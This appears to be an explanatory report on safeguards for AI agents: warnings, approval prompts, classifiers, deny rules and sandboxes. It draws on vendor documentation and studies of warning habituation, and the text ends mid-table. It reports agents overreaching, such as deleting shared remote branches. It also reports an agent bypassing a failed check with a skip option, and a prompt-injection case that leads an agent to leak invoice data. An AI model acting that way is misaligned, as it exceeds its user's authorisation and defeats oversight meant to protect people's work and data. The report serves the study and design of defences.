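# Warnings versus hard blocks as safeguards on AI agents

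## What are warnings, defaults and hard blocks on an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, rather than only producing text. It can run commands on a computer, change files, send email or spend money. A safeguard is any check that can inform someone about such an action, delay it or stop it. A warning is a safeguard that tells the recipient about a risk but leaves them free to go ahead. A hard block is a refusal that the person or agent at the point of action cannot override. Many safeguards fall between the two, and their effect depends heavily on the default, which is what happens if nobody makes a choice.

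*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, an agent for programmers, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies of it can sit both on a programmer's own machine and on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a text pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. This is overreach, an agent action that goes beyond what the user's task authorised. The agent had read a vague request too broadly, without anyone attacking or tricking it.

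The model inside an agent cannot delete anything itself. It produces a tool call, which is a request for one action, and an ordinary program around the model carries it out. A safeguard can still prevent harm after the request is made, as long as the program has not yet carried it out. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, describes how the program can pause at this point. It records an interruption instead of running the tool, then returns the pending request with a saved state of the run. Someone approves or rejects the request, perhaps much later, and the same run resumes from where it stopped. OpenAI advises developers to put checks right next to the tool that has the side effect, because checks on the user's input cover only the first agent in a chain and checks on the final output cover only the last. In the branch case, an input check would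 not have helped, because the instruction "clean up old branches" was harmless and the danger appeared only in the command.

### The range of interventions

The mildest safeguard only records what the agent does. If an agent deletes branches, for example, the deletion goes through and a log keeps the command and its result. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for the coding agent Codex, describes a log, off by default, that records whether each tool call was approved and whether the decision came from a user or a setting.

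A notification afterwards helps a little more, because someone learns of the deletion without having to look for it. This can be enough for file edits. Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking, and the user reviews the changes later and can restore the old text from the version history. A notification works badly for the branches, because a colleague's unfinished work may exist only on the server and would be gone before the message arrived.

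An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person says yes or no. The user would see the deletion command before it ran and could notice that it reached the server. But the user may miss this. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and people pay less attention to any message after repeated exposure, an effect known as habituation. Some designers therefore try to make agents ask less often. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a research system, sorts each tool call into execute, ask or refuse. It asks only when an action may be reasonable but has a particular gap or danger, such as a missing safety-critical detail, second-hand authority, an irreversible high-impact effect or a bulk change to a protected set of items. Deleting a batch of shared branches would seem to qualify.

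A stricter arrangement requires a second person. Copilot, an agent on the code-hosting service GitHub, proposes changes to a project, and GitHub requires another reviewer to approve each proposal before anyone can merge it. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, whoever requested the change cannot approve it. These rules cover merging, but a similar rule for deleting the branches would require approval from a teammate, who might recognise a name on the list that the user did not.

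A prompt makes the agent wait for a person's answer. Under a denial by default, the agent gets a refusal and carries on with something else, and a person has to step in to reverse it. Claude Code's auto mode, now the starting mode for most interactive sessions, works this way. A classifier, a model that labels each proposed action as acceptable or not, replaces the human approver, and Anthropic gives the branch deletion as an example of what it would block. The user has an override, a permitted way to go ahead despite the safeguard. According to Anthropic's manual, the user can approve the action from a list of recent blocks or state in the conversation exactly what the agent may do. Saying "You can force-push" (overwrite a branch's history on the server) is not specific enough unless the user also names the branch.

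A hard block is a denial that neither the agent nor the user can override. For example, an administrator can put a deny rule into settings that individual users cannot change. A deletion covered by the rule then fails, however clearly the user asks for it. The administrator can still lift the rule, but not from inside the session.

The strongest intervention removes the agent's ability to take an action. This can be done with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, or with a credential that has narrow powers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes cloud sessions that combine the two. The agent works in a sandbox with a restricted credential, and a separate service outside the sandbox checks each request to the code server before attaching the real credential. According to Anthropic's documentation, this service rejects branch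 deletions, so an agent can still misread a user's request, but its command to delete a branch will fail.

### Who is told, who decides, and what an override costs

The safeguards above range from weak to strong, but they also differ in who learns of an action, who decides whether to allow it, and how much effort it takes to reverse that decision.

Blocks differ in how much information the user and the agent receive. *Agent tool governance*, the manual for a feature that GitLab, another code-hosting platform, is testing, describes a mode called Always Deny. In this mode, the strictest setting, the agent never sees the forbidden tool and the user never gets a prompt. The user might notice only that the branches are still there. In auto mode, the user receives a notification of the block, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the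 refusal. An administrator may learn of either kind of block only from a log.

The user can decide whether to allow an action when it comes up, an administrator can decide months earlier, or a model can decide. Product menus do not always make clear who decides, and "approval" may not involve a person. For example, OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex setting that keeps the same sandbox and requires approval for the same actions, but has a second agent answer the requests instead of the user.

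Safeguards also differ in how much effort it takes to override them. An ordinary prompt takes one keystroke. In Codex, a user who disagrees with the reviewing agent types a command, picks the denied action from a list and gets one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer may refuse again. To get past an administrator's rule, the user has to message the administrator and wait. When Claude Code runs unattended, Anthropic has it deny calls that would need approval unless the developer has arranged for something to approve them, so a rule that would only prompt a user who is present can block the action when no one is there.

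A rule can block an agent from doing something that a person can still do. If a programmer forbids Claude Code to send anything to the server, the agent cannot delete branches there. The programmer can still delete them by typing the same command in a terminal, because the rule limits the agent's tool calls and not the programmer's own account. Often the programmer wants this. A team that wants nobody to delete a branch has to put the rule on the server, where it applies to both people and agents.

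### How current products express these choices

Most products have settled on some version of allow, ask and deny.

| Product | Action runs | A person decides | Action does not run | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Always Allow | Always Ask | Always Deny | – |
| Claude Code's permission rules | Allow | Ask | Deny | – |
| OpenAI's developer toolkit | Guardrail passes | Human review | Guardrail trips | – |
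| Strands Agents | Proceed | Confirm | Deny | Guide, Transform |

GitLab sorts tools by whether they read, write or delete. By default, it runs read tools without asking the user and asks before running the rest. The manual is unclear about tools that no rule covers. Under its default table, GitLab would ask the user before a deletion, but a later line gives Always Allow as the fallback. The owner of a group of projects sets the rules, and anyone running a single project may only keep or tighten them.

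In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides an ask rule, and both override an allow rule, however specific the allow rule is. Anthropic stresses that the surrounding program, not the model, enforces these rules. An instruction in a project's notes file, such as "never delete remote branches", affects what the agent tries but not what the program permits. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, call reliance on such notes "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Program-enforced rules can also fail. A rule that names an entire tool removes the tool from the agent's view, but a narrower rule matches the text of a command and can miss the same command written another way. For example, a rule against commands that begin "git push" does not catch the equivalent "git -C . push". Anthropic says that such a rule is not a security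 boundary and directs users who need one to the sandbox.

OpenAI instead distinguishes guardrails, which are automatic checks, from human review, which pauses the agent so a person can decide. Codex also separates the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. Under the usual defaults, a command that needs the network requires approval, so Codex would ask the user before deleting branches on a server even if nobody had written a rule about branches.

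Strands Agents' *Interventions* documents a toolkit with two responses that fit neither "warn" nor "block". Guide cancels the tool call and gives the model feedback for another attempt. Transform alters the call and lets it run. In the branch case, Guide could direct the agent to local branches only, while Transform could rewrite the command so it only lists what it would delete. Neither needs a person's attention. When several checks return different responses, Deny outranks Confirm, and Confirm outranks the others.

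A check can also break down. In Strands, this stops the whole run by default, but the developer can choose other behavior, including continuing as if the check had passed. In GitLab, the agent gets no tools if the rule service keeps failing.

### What surveys of permission systems found

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let people limit what the agent can reach, 15 paused for approval during a run and 14 accepted written policies. They found none that relied on a model to judge whether an action served the user's request. This is no longer true, because Claude Code now starts most sessions in a mode where a classifier makes many of these judgments.

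*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines a narrower question, which is how far individual users can set an agent's permissions instead of accepting one policy for every customer. For instance, a policy that sends passport details only to recognised airlines does not suit a traveller who books through a small specialist service, or one who never wants the details shared. The paper reviews 21 systems proposed from 2024 to 2026. Twelve tried to reduce the user's work, 11 based their policies on formal methods, and 12 enforced them deterministically, without relying on an AI model to decide. None did all three. Only six clearly let a user change or withdraw a permission later.

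Michael and Roesner then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat mode and its agent mode. Only three of the 21 proposals relied on the user to judge actions as they came up, but four of the five products did so at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. In Cowork, once a session had access to a folder, the user could not revoke it within the app.

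The most awkward result came from the Claude chatbot, which created an email draft without asking even though the setting for drafts was "Needs approval". The browser's log showed the call marked as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. The user had chosen an approval prompt but got an automatic decision without being told, and the only stricter setting was to block the action entirely. A setting's name is therefore weak evidence of whether the user or the system decides. However, an unsent draft does little harm, the researchers could study the product only from outside, and Anthropic may have changed it since.

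### Errors, and where to look for evidence

Any safeguard that sorts actions will sort some of them wrongly. A false positive is a harmless action that the safeguard flags or blocks, and a false negative is a harmful action that it lets through. The same command can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user authorised. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on the server. Blocking the deletion is a false positive if the user wanted those branches gone and nobody needed them, but allowing it is a false negative if the user meant only the local copies. The request doesn't specify which branches the user meant, so the safeguard can easily get this wrong. A more cautious safeguard usually produces fewer false negatives and more false positives.

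Research on these errors in agents is young, but tobacco control, medicine and product safety have used both warnings and prohibitions for decades. Cigarette packs carry health warnings, and many places forbid smoking indoors. Prescribing software interrupts doctors with soft stops, which they can dismiss, sometimes after giving a reason, and with hard stops, medicine's term for hard blocks. Manufacturers put labels and guards on dangerous products, and regulators ban some of these products. The main difference is that safeguards in those fields restrict people, while safeguards on agents restrict software acting for a person. Software does not tire of warnings, but it can attempt circumvention, which means reaching the prevented result by a route the safeguard's designer did not intend. It can do this within seconds and without its user knowing. In another case from Anthropic's log, a command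 to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check.

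## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Web browsers asked people to approve risky actions long before AI agents did. When a browser flags a page as possibly dangerous, it shows a full-page warning, and the user can turn back or click through to the page. Early laboratory studies found that most people clicked through, and many security experts concluded that warnings were useless. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested that belief by recording how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25 million warnings during ordinary browsing, mostly in May and June 2013.

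Most people heeded the most serious warnings. Firefox users clicked through 7% of warnings about malware (harmful software) and 9% of warnings about phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords). Chrome users clicked through 23% and 18%, respectively. The list of dangerous sites used for these warnings had very few errors, so people who turned back were nearly always right.

Users clicked through warnings about insecure connections more often. A browser shows an SSL warning when it cannot confirm that it has a private connection to the real site. The cause may be an attacker intercepting the traffic or a badly configured server, and the browser usually cannot distinguish between the two. Firefox users clicked through 33% of these warnings, and Chrome users 70.2%.

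Several things may explain why Chrome did so much worse. Firefox saved a user's decision about a site, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, when their security checks failed. These hard blocks made up 20% of Chrome's SSL warnings and 1% of Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt left them out of the click-through rates, so Chrome's rate covered fewer of the sites where people would have been most careful. They estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. A warning can therefore look ineffective partly because hard blocks have already stopped people in the clearest cases.

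Redesigning Chrome's SSL warning made users much more likely to heed it. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote the warning in plain words and gave it a new layout, with a bright blue button for turning back and the link to proceed hidden behind the word "Advanced". After Chrome adopted the new warning in August 2014, the share of SSL warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. Most of the gain came from the layout. In a trial before the release, the new text in the old layout raised the rate only from 30.9% to 32.1%, while the new text in the new layout raised it to 58.3%. People did not understand the danger much better, either. When a survey asked whether ignoring the warning might let a hacker read their email or give their computer malware, only 49% correctly chose the email, no better than guessing.

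The layout steered people towards safety without their having to know why. This suits a browser, because users rarely lose much by turning back. It suits an agent's prompts less well, because most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless and steering users towards refusing would mostly stop useful work.

### How attention fades

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as a form of learning. When people first see something, the brain builds a model of it and compares later sightings with that model. If they match, the brain responds less, even though the person hasn't decided to stop paying attention. The response partly recovers after a rest, and it also recovers when the thing changes enough to no longer fit the model.

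People start to habituate to warnings almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people security warnings in an fMRI scanner, which maps brain activity. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with later exposures. It fell considerably less when the warning changed its appearance each time.

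Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people over a five-day working week. Each day the participants viewed 260 images in the scanner, including 40 warnings that appeared four times each, while a camera tracked their eyes. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per viewing on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but only partly. It fell more slowly for the half of the warnings that changed colour, gained a symbol or moved on the screen.

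People can look at a warning less and still obey it, so the researchers also measured behaviour. They asked 102 students to install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. The students saw about five permission warnings a day. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and quizzed them on the list until they passed before the study began. At first the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and students whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. The students knew the rule from the first day, so ignorance cannot explain the drop. Some may have just wanted to finish the task.

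Browser data show a similar pattern outside experiments. Chrome users took a median of about 1.7 seconds to decide on the most common type of SSL error, but about 2.7 seconds on the rarer warnings about expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of fatigue. They also found that users of Linux and of test versions of the browsers, who probably have more technical skill, clicked through several kinds of warning more often than other people. Expertise may therefore not stop programmers who supervise agents from clicking through warnings.

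Vance and colleagues review an experiment that closely resembles supervising an agent. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic commissioned a similar test with an agent's approval prompts and got almost the same figure. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study, in which a research vendor recruited and paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded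 whether the tester approved it. The vendor changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command never ran.

The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Both allowed the other 110.

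Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like habituation, but that cannot be the main reason testers did poorly overall, because they already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking "yes", failed to understand the commands, or cared little about a machine that was not theirs.

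This last possibility is the study's main weakness. Participants weren't working on their own code, and more of them might have stopped at a command that threatened months of their own work. Browser research has had the same problem. In a laboratory study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 80% of participants clicked through Firefox's SSL warning, compared with 33% in Akhawe and Felt's field data for a slightly later version. More than 40% of the laboratory participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to complete the task. Anthropic's 13.6% may therefore be too low. But even if the error were as large as in the browser studies, the true rate would still be well below 89%.

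Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported a change it was about to make to its own product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A safeguard that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without the classifier's false positive rate.

Anthropic also reports data from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer outside Anthropic, agreed that constant approval requests do not make people safe, but noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

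### How developers decide what to read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's detailed questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Some look at only one part of the request, such as the file name or command title.

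Seventy-seven per cent of developers said they check a request more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when the request is unexpected. Thirty-one per cent said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Sixty-two per cent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it run commands with full control of the machine.

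Familiarity can make people less careful. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and a similar share watch an agent less closely once it has done well on several tasks. Deadlines can have the same effect. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything." Others relax when the agent runs in a sandbox, which may be reasonable because the sandbox limits the damage from a mistaken approval.

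Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval is poor evidence of what a user wants. Someone who has approved a command 20 times may trust it, or may be tired or in a hurry. If a product that learns from past choices treats tired approvals as a preference, it will stop asking for approval of commands the user no longer checks.

These answers are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media. People tend to overestimate how careful they are. Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught an obviously dangerous command. The two groups differ, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the self-reports.

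### What a prompt leaves out

Checking risky requests more carefully helps only if the approval prompt shows the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 31 of these, the user had seen an approval prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

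Some of the commands were too complicated to follow. Codex once asked permission to run a line that checked whether a file existed, printed an error if it did not, replaced some text in the file and then searched for the result. The user had to pick out the one part that changed anything. Short commands can show even less of what they will do. A user who approves "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step, authorises whatever code the file contains. A command to build a project can likewise run code from a malicious component that reads the user's private login keys.

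Willison gives a related example in which an attacker publishes a software package with instructions to download model files before running the tests, and the download tool secretly steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. A person who saw only the download command would be no more likely to stop it.

The 31 reports show that a developer could read every word of an uninformative prompt and still approve a dangerous action. They cannot show how often such prompts cause harm, because they come from people who noticed a problem and chose to publish it.

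### Asking less often

Anthropic reports that users now approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of the proposed commands if that share were harmless. But the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which it writes before starting work to describe the steps it will take.

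There are good reasons to expect people to read a plan more closely than an approval prompt. A plan comes once, at the start of a task, while prompts come dozens or hundreds of times a day. It describes the work in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they want, which they know better than the effect of a shell command. Rejecting a plan also gets them a better one.

This suggests that agents should ask less often and about larger decisions, but the evidence is weaker than the two percentages make it look. Users reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach, and nobody has tested how many people notice dangerous steps added to plans. Users also can't spot a dangerous action in a plan that doesn't mention it. If the plan for the branch clean-up said only "delete branches that are no longer in use", the user could approve it without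 realising that the agent would delete them from the shared server.

Another option is to ask for approval after the agent has finished. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area. The agent works without stopping, and the user then sees which files it has added, changed or deleted and decides whether to make the changes permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it and interrupted the user less. The review shows effects on files, so users don't have to decipher the agent's commands. But YoloFS can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so it still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. It also can't recall an email or restore branches on someone else's server.

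A third option is to let people set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

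Yan compared three designs. Some participants approved or denied each action. For others, a model reviewed the actions first, let eight run and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The rest wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these four categories ran automatically, and none of them was overreach.

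| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic reviewer | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules also did not reliably reduce total time, including the time spent writing them.

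The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the prompts arrived, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically. Every attempt to read private information that day was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only overreach, but just ten of the 35 participants chose one, while 23 chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, and wanting to see each case first is natural.

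The automatic reviewer flagged ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, but participants then approved 46% of the overreach cases. Detecting every case therefore gave only partial protection, because participants made the final decision. Blocking all ten actions would have prevented the overreach, but it would also have stopped three actions that the tasks required.

Participants with standing rules approved more of the prompts they saw than the other groups did. This is partly because people who felt strongly about private information could choose "never", so only the more relaxed participants saw prompts about it. But selection can explain little of the difference for spending, where 31 of 35 people chose "ask". Of those, 61% approved the lounge pass, compared with 32% of the participants who were asked to approve every action. Yan's experiment does not show why.

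The study is also limited because no real money or data was at stake and its four categories were broad. Users may also welcome some overreach, so the blocking rates understate how well people protected their own interests. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and someone who would enjoy the lounge isn't making a mistake by approving the purchase of a pass.

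Yan first assigned participants to the three designs at random, but later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group, to bring it closer in size to the others. Yan repeated the analysis without these late recruits, which left only 16 people in the group. The gap between them and people asked to approve every action grew to 25 points (interval 10 to 40), so the late recruits did not create the result.

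### When people heed a warning

When they had to approve every action, Yan's participants refused more than half of those that overreached, even though they had no software background. Anthropic's professional testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but Yan's prompts had advantages that many coding prompts lack. They described each action in plain language, with the amount, the recipient or the data involved. There were only 18 prompts, and seven gave the user some reason to object.

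People heed warnings more when warnings are rare. Felt and colleagues found that most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month, and that users heeded the redesigned warning about as often after several months as at its release (61% and 62%). The students in the app store study saw about five warnings a day and heeded far fewer of them within three weeks. Changing the warnings' appearance only slowed this decline, and a programmer who faces hundreds of prompts a day would probably get used to the changes too.

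A warning also has to state the specific problem in its main text. Chrome's old SSL warning did this, and users clicked through 57% of the warnings about expired certificates, compared with 82% of those about certificates from an unknown issuer. Firefox put the reason in a second dialog, after the user had begun to make an exception, and users went ahead between 80% and 88% of the time for every common fault. Links to further information did not help, since Chrome users opened the explanation for only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

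Whether an agent's action is dangerous may depend on what happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks the user to approve sending the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

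Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe. With a conventional prompt, which gave a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also gave the exact details, they approved 43%. Adding the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done reduced this to 33%. The fourth prompt contained the same facts as the log but summed up the result in a sentence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. People who saw this prompt approved 24%.

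Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The summary's benefit over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, people using the summary approved 8 points fewer unsafe requests, but the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the summary or the log. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to stay alert than someone supervising an agent on an ordinary day.

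Better prompts also take longer to read. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the summary, compared with 16 seconds with the conventional prompt. People approved slightly fewer safe requests with the summary, 86% instead of 92%. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take almost half an hour, so prompts that people can understand are practical only if they appear rarely.

Finally, people need a safe alternative that lets them keep working. A browser user who heeds a warning can usually find another page, but a programmer who refuses a command may be left with a stalled task or have to do the job by hand, as some developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues do with deletions. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether and how an action can be undone, so that users can focus their caution on actions that can't be.

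In the branch case, a good prompt would appear because the command would affect the shared server. It would show how many branches the agent was about to delete and who had last worked on them, and include an option to delete only the local copies. The user would probably read it if the agent had not already asked about 50 harmless commands that morning, so some other safeguard would have to handle those commands.

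## What happens when software blocks an agent's action?

In Claude Code's auto mode, the program decides on each tool call without asking the user. It applies fixed allow and deny rules first and uses a classifier only when those rules don't decide the call. Read-only actions generally run without the classifier, as do most edits to files inside the project. Auto mode ignores any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one covering every command that starts with "python", because the riskiest commands could otherwise skip the classifier.

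In the branch case, listing the branches changes nothing, so the agent can do it freely. No rule covers the command to delete them, so Claude Code sends it to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't flag the command, it runs. If the filter does flag it, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

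The second stage checks the command against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user has asked for. The default block list from March 2026, which Willison reproduced, includes deleting remote branches. The user's request could still authorise the deletion, but Anthropic tells the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised. The user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" without mentioning the server, so the classifier should block the deletion. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, usually with the name of the rule it broke. It can then delete the local copies or ask the user about the remote branches.

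The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's notes file, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot argue for approval, and hostile text on a web page does not reach the classifier directly. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and outputs, the classifier did worse on tests of overreach. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages along with the explanations and outputs, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The drawback in the branch case is that the classifier never receives the list of branches, so it cannot tell whose work the agent is about to delete.

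### Why the second look misses more

Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together in March 2026.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 tool calls came from Anthropic employees, and the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

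The second stage re-examines only the actions that the filter flagged, so it can release those actions but can't catch any that the filter let through. Adding it can therefore only lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate. Out of 10,000 ordinary actions, the filter alone would have stopped about 850, and the second stage cleared all but about 40. It also cleared some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged. The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

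In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change), and the classifier treats this as consent to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, the user approved something similar earlier, and the classifier applies that approval to the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Better detection of dangerous commands would not help much here, because the command itself doesn't show what the user agreed to.

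### After the refusal

When the classifier refuses an action, the session continues and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Unattended runs have no user to ask, so Anthropic originally ended them at that limit, but it now lets the agent keep working without the refused action.

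Because the agent can try again after a block, most false positives only delay the task. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 200 harmless actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false block, if the errors were independent. If every block ended the session, long tasks would often fail unnecessarily. False positives do more harm when the classifier lacks a basic fact, such as that a server belongs to the user's company, because it may then refuse the same harmless action repeatedly.

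Blocks are fairly common in practice. A team at the technology company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published. The team did not report how many of those denials were mistakes.

Other research supports letting the agent continue. In experiments reported in *ToolSafe* (2026), a safeguard that ended the run when it detected an attack made agents safer, but they finished noticeably fewer harmless tasks. Giving the agent feedback instead improved both safety and task completion.

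Explaining a refusal can also help an agent recover from it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare notice that a call had not run with one that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. With the fuller notice, agents repeated blocked calls less often and recovered from 48 refusals instead of 34. Four of the five models completed more tasks. Average task success was 70.9% with the hints and 68.9% without, compared with 72.7% when nothing blocked the agents.

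### Refusals that a request cannot unlock

Anthropic calls the branch deletion a soft deny, because a specific enough request from the user can unlock it. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is a hard deny, meaning the classifier should refuse it however clearly the user asks. A hard deny is a hard block within auto mode, but the user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

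Most of the known misses came from misjudged consent, so a rule that ignores consent removes a common source of error. It also blocks users who know what they are asking for, so it suits only actions that they should almost never delegate. The classifier can still miss an action that falls under the rule. For actions that must never run, Anthropic points administrators to ordinary deny rules instead.

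### Warnings addressed to the agent

Auto mode also warns the agent. A separate check scans web pages, files and other tool results for prompt injection, or instructions planted to take over an agent. If the check finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context but still delivers the text. Similarly, when a Claude Code agent delegates work to a second agent and the classifier flags that work, the first agent still gets the second agent's report, with a security warning at the top. Reading a suspicious page does no damage by itself, and the classifier still checks what the agent tries to do next.

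A warning on its own may do little. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to predict the consequences of an agent's proposed actions. In one condition, the agent could consult the prediction but was free to ignore it. In another, the agent had to revise any action that failed a check based on the prediction. The table shows how well agents followed safety rules in digital office work, on a scale from 0 to 100.

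| Model | No prediction | Prediction as advice | Prediction as gate |
|---|---|---|---|
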